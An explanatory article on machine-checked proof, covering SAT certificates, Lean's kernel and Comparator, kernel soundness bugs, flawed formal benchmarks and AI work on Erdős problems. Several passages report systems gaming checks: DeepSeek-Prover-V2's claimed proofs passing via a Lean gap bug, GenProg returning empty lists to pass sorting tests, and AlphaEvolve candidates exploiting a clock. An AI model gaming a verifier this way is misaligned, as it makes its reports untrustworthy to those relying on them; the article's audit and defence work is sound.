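Boolean algebra is the algebra of "true" and "false". Let x + y mean "x or y" and n(x) mean "not x". In 1933, the mathematician E. V. Huntington published three equations from which all the laws of Boolean algebra follow. Two of them allow the terms of a sum to change order and grouping. Shortly afterward, Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

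n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The equation is true in Boolean algebra. If x is true, both inner sums are true, so their negations are false and the whole expression is true. If x is false, the expression reduces to n(n(y) + y), which is false because either y or n(y) is true.

The hard part is proving the converse, that every system obeying Robbins's equations, called a Robbins algebra, is Boolean. Robbins and Huntington could not prove this, and the logician Alfred Tarski later studied it with his students. In the early 1980s, S. Winker made the problem easier by proving that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C) or C + D = C.

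*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how the program EQP completed the proof. McCune gave EQP the Robbins equation and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x). The program combined equations to derive new ones until it reached a contradiction.

A reader can follow one such combination by hand. Let p stand for x + y and q for n(x + n(y)), so that the Robbins equation becomes n(n(p) + q) = x. The equation holds for all elements, so it also holds with q in place of x and p in place of y:

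n(n(q + p) + n(q + n(p))) = q

The second part, n(q + n(p)), is x, so n(n(q + p) + x) = q. The program can combine this new equation with others in the same way.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly, partly because the terms of a sum can appear in any order. In an example from Hurd (2004), *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, EQP's methods reduced the number of ways to match two expressions from 1,044,569 to 139. The successful search took about eight days and found the proof on October 10, 1996. In a passage that Marciszewski (1997) quotes in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, McCune explains that he had run the program many times, looked at the output and adjusted the settings.

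EQP could not yet write out its proofs in full detail, so McCune used its proof to guide another prover, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter recorded every step. A third program, simple enough for people to inspect, checked the record, so readers did not have to trust EQP. McCune had Winker's results checked in the same way.

Several people then reworked the proof. McCune's later paper, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, proves directly that every Robbins algebra has elements with C + D = C, so the proof no longer needs Winker's other condition. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, filled in the computer's proof and rewrote it in a different notation, which Kauffman argues made it accessible to people. Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, formalized a proof in the Mizar system, drawing on a simplified version by Dahn. *Robbins Algebra* (Veroff, 2002)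 gives a single derivation of Huntington's equation that does not go through Winker's conditions.

### A certificate for four clauses

Other nonexistence claims concern a finite number of possibilities, but far too many to list. Researchers often translate such a claim into a formula whose variables can be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several alternatives. A SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") is a program that looks for values that satisfy every clause. Any such values it finds are a witness. If none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver can record a proof of this as a certificate.

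Here is a small unsatisfiable formula:

1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. a or not b
4. not a or not b

The certificate has two lines:

5. b
6. contradiction

To check line 5, we suppose that b is false. Clause 1 then requires a to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, which is impossible, so b must be true. To check line 6, we use the fact that b is true. Clause 3 then requires a to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, so no values satisfy all four clauses.

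Each line must follow from the clauses before it, so any solution to the original formula would also satisfy every derived clause. No solution can satisfy a contradiction, so the original formula has none. If clause 4 were missing, line 5 would still be correct, but the check of line 6 would end with a and b both true and no conflict. The checker would reject the certificate, which is the correct result because those values satisfy the other three clauses.

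Hard formulas need to be split into cases. In the example, the split could be on a: if a is true, clauses 2 and 4 conflict, and if a is false, clauses 1 and 3 conflict. Real problems can have millions of cases, which different processors solve separately. The certificate then needs an extra part proving that the cases cover every possibility.

### DRAT, LRAT and verified checkers

The standard format for these certificates is DRAT, a list of clauses to add and delete. The checker accepts a new clause if assuming it is false leads to a contradiction through forced steps like the ones above. Deleting clauses speeds up later checks, and it is safe because removing a requirement can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

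DRAT also permits some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them can't remove the last solution. The certificate marks one alternative, x, in each such clause. For every existing clause that contains "not x", the checker joins the new clause to the rest of the old one and applies the ordinary test to the result. If a solution to the existing clauses violates the new one, making x true satisfies the new clause. The change could only violate a clause that contains "not x", but the test guarantees that another alternative in that clause is already true.

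Solvers need this rule to exploit symmetry. Suppose a problem asks for a coloring of numbers in which red and blue are interchangeable. The problem doesn't force the number 1 to be red, but any solution in which 1 is blue becomes one in which 1 is red when the colors are swapped. A solver can therefore require 1 to be red and skip the solutions in which it is blue. *Computer-assisted graph theory*, a 2025 survey, describes another way to use symmetry, called SAT Modulo Symmetries, in which a separate program examines each partly built graph and steers the solver away from relabeled copies of the same graph.

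LRAT adds hints to DRAT that list the clauses forcing each step. In the example, the hints for line 5 would be clauses 1 and 2, and those for line 6 would be clauses 5, 3 and 4. The checker no longer has to search for these clauses, so even a formally verified checker is fast enough for very large certificates. Researchers have proved such checkers correct with several proof assistants. A bug in the solver can then lead to a rejected certificate, but it can't get a satisfiable formula accepted as unsatisfiable.

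### Coloring numbers

The Schur number S(k) is the largest n for which one can color the whole numbers from 1 to n with k colors so that no a, b and c of the same color satisfy a + b = c. A person can work out S(2) by hand. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5, so S(2) is 4.

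Heule (2017) proved in *Schur Number Five* that S(5) is 160. The formula has a variable for each combination of a number and a color, such as "8 is green". Some clauses require every number to have a color. Others prevent the three numbers in an equation from all having the same color. For 3 + 5 = 8, one clause requires at least one of the numbers not to be green, and similar clauses cover the other colors. A solver can find a coloring up to 160 in less than a minute. Proving that none exists up to 161 took just over 14 CPU years (one CPU year is one processor core running for a year).

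Heule split the problem into 10,330,615 cases. The certificate has three parts: 35 megabytes for the symmetry between colors, more than two petabytes (two million gigabytes) for the individual cases, and 3 gigabytes to show that the cases cover everything. Converting the part for the individual cases to LRAT took about 20.5 CPU years, and checking it with a verified program took another 15.6. Checking took longer than the search, unlike with the factors of RSA-896, but it removed the need to trust the solver.

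A year earlier, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, had settled the related question of whether the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple. Such a triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Before this result, nobody knew whether such a limit existed.

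In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Because 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either part would complete a Pythagorean triple. The two sums can be checked by hand, but the claim about every valid division depends on the computation.

The proof was almost 200 terabytes, too large to share, so Heule and his coauthors published a 68-gigabyte file that describes the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and check it in another 16,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a repeat of the computation with a formally verified checker. Solving took 508 CPU days and the final check took 2,608.

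SAT solvers still produce witnesses too. The weak Schur problem forbids a + b = c within a color only when a and b are different. According to Heule, mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that 196 was the maximum for five colors. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) refutes this with a coloring of the numbers from 1 to 207, found by solving a formula with 1,035 variables and 56,334 clauses. The paper gives a list of numbers for each of the five colors, so a reader can check that every number from 1 to 207 appears exactly once and that no list contains two different numbers and their sum.

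### Cubes in seven dimensions

In 1930, Keller conjectured that if identical cubes fill a space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. In the plane, this means that two squares share a whole edge. Oskar Perron proved the conjecture for up to six dimensions in 1940. In 2002, John Mackey found a counterexample in eight dimensions, which also refuted the conjecture in every higher dimension and left only dimension seven open.

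In *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019), Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues proved the conjecture in dimension seven. Earlier mathematicians had turned this case into a question about a graph whose points are sequences of seven digits from 0 to 5. A line joins two points if they differ in at least two positions and by exactly 3 in at least one. The conjecture is false in this dimension only if the graph contains 128 points that are all joined to one another.

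The graph has 6⁷, or 279,936, points, but they fall into 128 groups with no lines inside any group, so a set of 128 points that are all joined to each other must contain exactly one from each group. The formula therefore only has to describe the digits of 128 points, which takes 39,424 variables and 200,320 clauses. With general-purpose methods for removing symmetries, the search would still have taken a few CPU years. Brakensiek and colleagues used symmetries specific to the problem to shorten it, and a solver found that no such set exists. A formally verified checker certified the result.

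The certificate does not include all of this symmetry argument. One step uses the fact that the conjecture is true in dimension six, which would be hard to express in the formula. The certificate also leaves out the earlier reduction to the graph. To rely less on the newest version of that reduction, the researchers solved two larger formulas that correspond to older versions.

### Thirty points and an empty hexagon

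In a set of points in the plane with no three on a line, an empty hexagon is a convex hexagon with six of the points as its corners and none of the others inside. Mark Overmars had found a set of 29 points without one. Heule and Scheucher (2024) proved in *Happy Ending* that every such set of 30 points has one, so 30 is the smallest number that guarantees one.

There are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, but their exact positions don't matter. Heule and Scheucher sorted the points from left to right and gave each triple a variable that records whether the third point is above or below the line through the other two. These variables determine whether a point is inside a triangle, and therefore whether a hexagon is empty.

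Some combinations of values don't correspond to any real set of points. The proof still holds, because ruling out every combination also rules out those that do. But a solution to the formula for 29 points wouldn't by itself prove that such a set exists, whereas Overmars's actual points do.

The researchers estimated that the computation would take about 1,000 CPU years with a straightforward formula. They shortened it after noticing that the solver was discarding some of the conditions. A set must contain an empty hexagon if it contains a suitable hexagon in which one particular triangle is empty, because if a point lies in one of the outer triangles, replacing the hexagon's corner with the point nearest that triangle's base gives a smaller hexagon. Such improvements, together with a better way of splitting the problem, reduced the time to about two CPU years.

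The solver passed each proof directly to a verified checker on another processor core, so the researchers never had to store the full certificate. It compares with the two number-coloring certificates as follows:

| Problem | Possible up to | Cases | Solving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | 7,824 | 1,000,000 | about 4 CPU years | about 1.8 CPU years | almost 200 terabytes (DRAT) |
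| Schur number five | 160 | 10,330,615 | just over 14 CPU years | about 36 CPU years, with conversion | 2.18 petabytes (compressed LRAT) |
| Empty hexagon | 29 points | 312,418 | just under 2 CPU years | included in solving time | 180 terabytes (LRAT) |

### Proving that the formula is the right one

A certificate proves only that a formula has no solution. Even if the verifier is sound, the result applies to the mathematical problem only if the formula represents that problem correctly. Suppose a program that writes the clauses for the two-color Schur problem mistakenly also forbids 1 and 4 from having the same color. The formula for the numbers up to 4 then has no solution, and a solver would produce a valid certificate. But coloring 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue solves the original problem.

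Testing the program on a case with a known solution would catch this mistake, but not all others. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists three things that must be correct in such a proof: the encoding, the program that implements it and the checker. It describes the correctness of the encoding as impossible to guarantee formally.

For simple problems, people can inspect the encoding themselves. Heule left the Schur encoding unverified because a dozen lines of straightforward code can generate it, and the program for the Pythagorean triples has 19 lines. The empty hexagon formula is harder to inspect because it relies on geometric shortcuts that Heule and Scheucher had only sketched.

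Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) closed this gap in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, using the proof assistant Lean. They defined an empty hexagon using Lean's existing definition of a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains given points. They then proved that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would give a solution to the formula, so if the formula has no solution, no such points exist.

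The most delicate part was the claim that one can rearrange any set of points into a standard order without changing which hexagons are empty. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved it by rotating, shifting and transforming the points in six steps, and showed that each step preserves the relevant above-or-below relations or reverses them all. They also found two mistakes in the original work, neither of which affected the result. The argument assumed that x/y increases from point to point, when only y/x does, and Heule and Scheucher had misprinted a condition in the paper that they had programmed correctly.

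The researchers then generated the formula with a program they had verified in Lean and solved all 312,418 cases again. Solving them took 25,876.5 CPU hours on different hardware. A separate calculation confirmed that the cases covered every possibility. The formalization took about 300 hours of work and 4,700 lines of Lean.

Checking the proof in Lean also made it easier to adapt. One of the researchers changed the formula to prove a related result, that any 17 points with no three on a line include the corners of a convex hexagon, which may have other points inside. The researcher did not understand that part of the proof but could rely on Lean to check the change.

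A separate verified program, cake_lpr, checked the enormous certificate instead of Lean, and the researchers added its conclusion to Lean as an axiom. They therefore still have to trust that the formula cake_lpr checked is the same one that appears in the Lean proof.

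## Proof assistants and what must be trusted

The proof about empty hexagons was possible because one finite formula covers every set of 30 points. Most open problems cannot be settled with such a formula or a witness. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority require a proof of a general statement.

One example is a question Erdős first considered in 1931, about sets of n whole numbers from 1 to N in which different selections always have different sums. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, with N = 8, which is 0.5 × 2⁴. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, with N = 7, or about 0.44 × 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that the ratio N/2ⁿ is always above some fixed positive number.

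Anyone can check a set such as 3, 5, 6 and 7, but no single set refutes the conjecture, because the fixed number could be smaller than that set's ratio. The best earlier construction reached a ratio of about 0.22. In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the ratio can be arbitrarily small. That claim covers infinitely many sets, so verifying it meant checking the proof.

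### Statements, proof terms and the kernel

In the proof assistant Lean, an author writes a statement in a formal language and then a proof, usually as a series of short commands called tactics. A tactic might simplify an equation or start an argument by induction. Lean runs the tactics to build a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in a much more basic language. The kernel, a small program within Lean, then checks that the term proves the statement.

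Suppose the statement is "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair (p, q), where p proves P and q proves Q. The proof term is a function that takes this pair and returns (q, p). The kernel checks that the first element of the returned pair proves Q and the second proves P. If the function returned (p, q) instead, the kernel would reject it because the first element would not be a proof of Q.

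A proof of a statement about all whole numbers works similarly. The term can contain a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for any number n into a proof for n + 1. The kernel checks these two parts once, and together they cover every whole number.

Mathematicians normally allow three axioms in addition to Lean's basic rules. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another makes equivalent objects equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The third, the axiom of choice, allows picking an element from any nonempty collection.

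An author can add other axioms, and the kernel doesn't check whether they are reasonable. If someone added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it. Authors can also use a placeholder to fill a gap in a proof, which Lean records as an axiom that can prove any statement. A reader therefore needs to know which axioms a proof depends on, and Lean can list them.

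Unlike a search for witnesses, a proof check in Lean can settle a conjecture either way, because an optimizer can submit a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. The exception is a conjecture that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor refute.

### Why a compiled file is weaker evidence

Tactics and other code in a Lean file run while Lean compiles it, and this code can do almost anything an ordinary program can. It could interfere with the reported verdict or add a theorem to Lean's records without sending the proof to the kernel. A proof can also rely on Lean's compiler for a long calculation. The compiler is much larger than the kernel, and Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

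Replaying a proof closes most of these gaps. A separate program runs the kernel on all the finished proof terms from the start, ignoring what happened during compilation.

The difference affected published results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic that searches for a suitable next step could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the model's claimed proofs of competition problems depended on this bug, one from the miniF2F benchmark and two from PutnamBench.

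Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happens. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on the 659 problems in PutnamBench, using a version of Lean that still had the bug. In one setup the model wrote whole proofs, and in the other a tree search chose which partial plans to pursue. The researchers then listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled and removed those that depended on the placeholder:

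| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before audit | Problems solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The audit removed between 31 and 44 percent of the apparent solutions. For whole proofs, quadrupling the attempts seemed to solve five more problems but really solved only one more. Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already learned to write proofs of this kind, and the tree search gave it more chances to produce one that compiled, so they don't attribute the problem to the search.

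### Comparator and the trusted base

The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, maintains a program called Comparator for checking proofs from sources that might cheat. The user supplies a trusted version of the statement, and Comparator compares the submission with it:

1. It compiles the trusted statement and the submission in separate sandboxes, which restrict the files that any code can change.
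2. It checks that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement and uses the same definitions. Otherwise a submission could redefine "prime", for instance, to make a theorem about primes trivial.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It replays the whole submission through the kernel.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator does not address the bug behind the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs. But Vamshi and Yang caught such proofs just by listing their axioms, and Comparator rejects any proof that depends on the placeholder.

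The trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for an acceptance to mean what it says. With Comparator, it has four main parts:

- the kernel, which checks the proof terms
- the three logical axioms, which have to be consistent with Lean's other rules
- Comparator itself, which compares the statements and axioms
- the sandbox, which keeps the submission's code from tampering with the verdict

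The compiler and hardware that run these programs also have to work. The trusted base doesn't include the model that wrote the proof, its tactics or its explanation. Someone still has to check that the trusted statement expresses the intended problem, because Comparator only checks that the submission matches that statement.

### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel can let users "prove" a contradiction, from which every statement follows. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), the kernel's developers introduced some bugs of this kind when they extended it for Lean 4, partly to make it faster.

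In 2026, AI models made kernel bugs easier to find. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), malicious code could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

The next bug surfaced in a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on July 25. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan isolated the bug on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour after the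 report. According to that day's release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug worked even against Comparator.

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel that many people use as a second check. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as evidence against storing proof terms. Their main advantage is supposed to be that other programs can recheck them, but they use a lot of memory, and Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. An older design, which Robin Milner introduced, stores no proof terms and relies on the programming language to ensure that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle, which follows this design, has had soundness bugs too.

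De Moura replies that the proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so anyone using the current version would have caught the false proof. A second kernel is therefore useful if it is up to date, but its errors aren't always independent of the first kernel's. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. According to Lean's notes on a later kernel fix, nanoda also accepted the false proof that the fix addressed.

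Some failures come from outside the kernel's logic. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked because of a fault in a basic function for cutting pieces out of text.

The July bugs show that Lean's kernel was not an exact verifier at the time. Earlier Lean proofs may still be correct, because a bug affects only proofs that rely on it. Anyone can recheck an old proof with the repaired kernel.

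### Kernels with their own proofs

In October, the developers added four more kernels to Lean, along with a command that runs a proof through all of them. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, singles out con-leche, the first kernel written in Lean that comes with a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts describes something that exists in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

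The official kernel checked that proof, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Con-leche could also give a wrong answer if Lean's compiler translated it incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a version in Rust, another programming language, and to prove that it follows the same checking method. A single compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

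In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and mathematicians used the new kernel, con-leche, to help confirm it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes this check and reports that no AI agent Breitner has seen tried to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 ended up relying on a bug without being asked to, though that bug was outside the kernel.

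### FrontierMath Erdős

On September 1, 2026, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that uses Comparator to grade attempts at open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August. He looked for problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model must submit a complete Lean proof of a conjecture or its negation. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

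A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but counting the failed attempts, the benchmark's budget comes to about $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom left out Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture because it cost $405.

In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, including the original two. These attempts and the benchmark run cost more than $220,000 in total. Astra solved two of the five in only one of three attempts, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

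The scores may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

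More solutions soon followed. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released in October. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not an updated benchmark score.

### Whether AI mostly finds counterexamples

Counterexamples suit a search with an exact verifier, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was among the best-known AI results of 2026. If most AI results were like it, a short calculation could confirm them, and proof assistants would matter less.

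In the available counts, counterexamples are no more common among AI results than among human results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of 372 results, or 21 percent, were counterexamples.

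These figures describe successes, so they don't show whether AI finds counterexamples more easily than proofs. That would require knowing how many of the attempted conjectures were false. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the results cover only the 372 on which it reported progress.

A reader also can't always check a counterexample by calculation. One of Astra's two benchmark solutions refuted a conjecture about graphs that are almost two-colorable, meaning every part with n points becomes two-colorable after removing at most f(n) lines. The conjecture was that such a graph can still need infinitely many colors, however slowly f grows. Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's answer a disproof by counterexample. The counterexample is a particular slow-growing f, and it refutes the conjecture only because Astra also proved that three colors are enough for every such graph with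 this f.

Most AI results therefore depend on a person or a program checking a general argument. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and that none of the three had a Lean version. The post also warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had run these tests systematically by mid-November.

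## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A sound kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Suppose the specification for a sorting program is "the output is in order". An empty list meets it, because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A program that always returns an empty list therefore meets the specification for every input, and one could prove this in Lean.

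GenProg is a system that repairs faulty software through simulated evolution. When it was given a broken sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. Joel Lehman and dozens of other researchers describe the case in a collection of surprises from digital evolution.

The repaired specification requires the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing as often as it does in the input. Requiring only that the same numbers appear would be too weak, because a program could then turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each input.

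AlphaEvolve found a similar gap in Bérczi's work on ranking functions. These functions assign a value to each stage of a geometric procedure, and the value has to fall often enough to show that the procedure ends. According to *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, some early candidates exploited information that worked as a clock, such as the number of certain objects the procedure had created so far, which can make the value fall steadily without measuring any progress. Bérczi then restricted the information the functions could use.

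### An audit of five benchmarks

Researchers test theorem-proving models on collections of problems that people or language models have translated into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on five of these collections: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. The checkers reported 4,833 findings in 10,318 statements, counting 13 published versions of the collections separately.

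Most of the findings are warnings. For example, one checker reports a subtraction of natural numbers as a possible error if it can't prove that the first number is at least as large as the second. The researchers examined a sample of 55 warnings by hand and found 13 false alarms. Different versions of a collection also share many problems, so 4,833 is not a count of distinct defects.

The checkers mechanically confirmed a defect for 398 findings, for example by producing a counterexample to the statement. Half of these were ProverBench axioms, which a model could cite in a proof as if someone had proved them.

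### Missing and contradictory conditions

A competition problem in CombiBench starts with 997 points in the plane and marks the midpoint of every pair in red. The task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the formal statement was false and no model could have proved it. The corrected version adds the requirement.

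A missing condition can also make a problem too easy. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is, roughly, a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p. The Lean version left out both conditions on p, so one can choose p = 5, which doesn't divide 312. The Sylow subgroup then contains only the identity element, and that subgroup is always normal.

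The effect of omitting a condition depends on its role in the statement. In the first problem, the condition was an assumption, so leaving it out made the claim stronger, and false. In the second, it restricted what the solver had to find, so leaving it out made the claim weaker.

Contradictory assumptions make a theorem vacuous. "If x is less than 0 and greater than 0, then x is 17" is true because no x meets the assumptions, so Lean rightly accepts a proof of it.

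Such contradictions can be hard to see. Another CombiBench problem describes an endless repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. To express "shortest", the Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and moving a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so by Lean's definition 0 is a period of every sequence. No sequence could meet the assumptions, and a model could prove the theorem without showing anything about periodic sequences. Restricting the condition to numbers greater than 0 fixes the statement.

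### When 2 − 3 equals 0

Lean's functions have to return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0 because there are no negative numbers. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative real number. These conventions can change the meaning of a formula that looks familiar, though they don't make Lean inconsistent.

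In one example from the audit, a quantity on day t is t² − 12t + 180, and the problem asks on which of the first six days it equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version used natural numbers, in which 4 − 24 is 0, so the formula gives 180 on day 2, as it does on the other five days. The formal statement that the answer is day 2 is therefore false.

Another problem asks for the smallest whole number n for which 1/2 is less than n/9. The answer is 5. But the formal version uses whole-number division, which drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 stays 0 until n reaches 9. The answer to the formal problem is therefore 9, not 5.

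If the original problem contains a mistake, a faithful translation will contain it too. A ProverBench problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy through the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The source had swapped x and u. With the correct formula, u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, the first solution is x = 1 and y = 4, which makes both sides 16.

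### Effects on benchmark scores

False statements lower a model's score because they add problems that nobody can solve. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover solved two. The researchers chose these 20 because they were defective, so the test doesn't show how much a whole benchmark's score would change.

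Statements that are too weak raise scores. The models the researchers tested solved a smaller share of the problems in a human-corrected version of ProofNet than in the original. The same benchmark can also contain defects that lower scores, and the two kinds can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are right.

### Nine solved statements and four settled problems

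Open problems carry a further risk because there is no known solution to compare with the formal one. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Experts on the team checked that each of the nine statements matched the original conjecture.

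Adamczewski and Bloom later compared the nine statements with the problems they came from. The statements belong to seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously settled:

| Erdős problem | Statements solved | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | Settled, by disproving a weaker variant |
| 125 | 1 | Settled |
| 152 | 1 | Settled |
| 846 | 1 | Settled |
| 741 | 2 | Listed as solved, but one reading is still open |
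| 12 | 2 | Open, with two of three parts solved |
| 138 | 1 | Open, with only a variant solved |

The two counts are compatible, since a Lean statement can faithfully state one part of a problem, or a variant that Erdős also posed. Disproving the weaker variant of problem 26 was more than the problem required, because it also disproved the problem's stronger claim.

Problem 741 depends on the word "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. The numbers whose first digit is 1, for example, make up one ninth of the numbers up to 999,999 but about five ninths of those up to 1,999,999. The share keeps rising and falling between these values, so the set has no exact density, only a lower density of one ninth and an upper density of five ninths.

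The first part of the problem asks whether one can always split a set A, whose sums of two members have positive density, into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer is no for exact density and yes for upper density, and the question is still open for lower density. Both proofs are correct, so Lean could not have determined which question Erdős meant. After the system's first proofs, people changed "density" to "upper density" in this problem and to "lower density" in problem 125.

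In another case, AlphaProof Nexus solved a question that the mathematician Ben Green had posed in a list of problems, about whether two classes of functions are the same. The version it solved covered only real-valued functions, and Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that the counterexample was correct.

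### Erdős problem 124

The AI system Aristotle solved an easier reading of Erdős problem 124, but published accounts differ on what went wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the Lean statement as weaker than Erdős intended and write that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the public collection that supplied the statement, acknowledges that the statement had an unintended extra assumption but adds that Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

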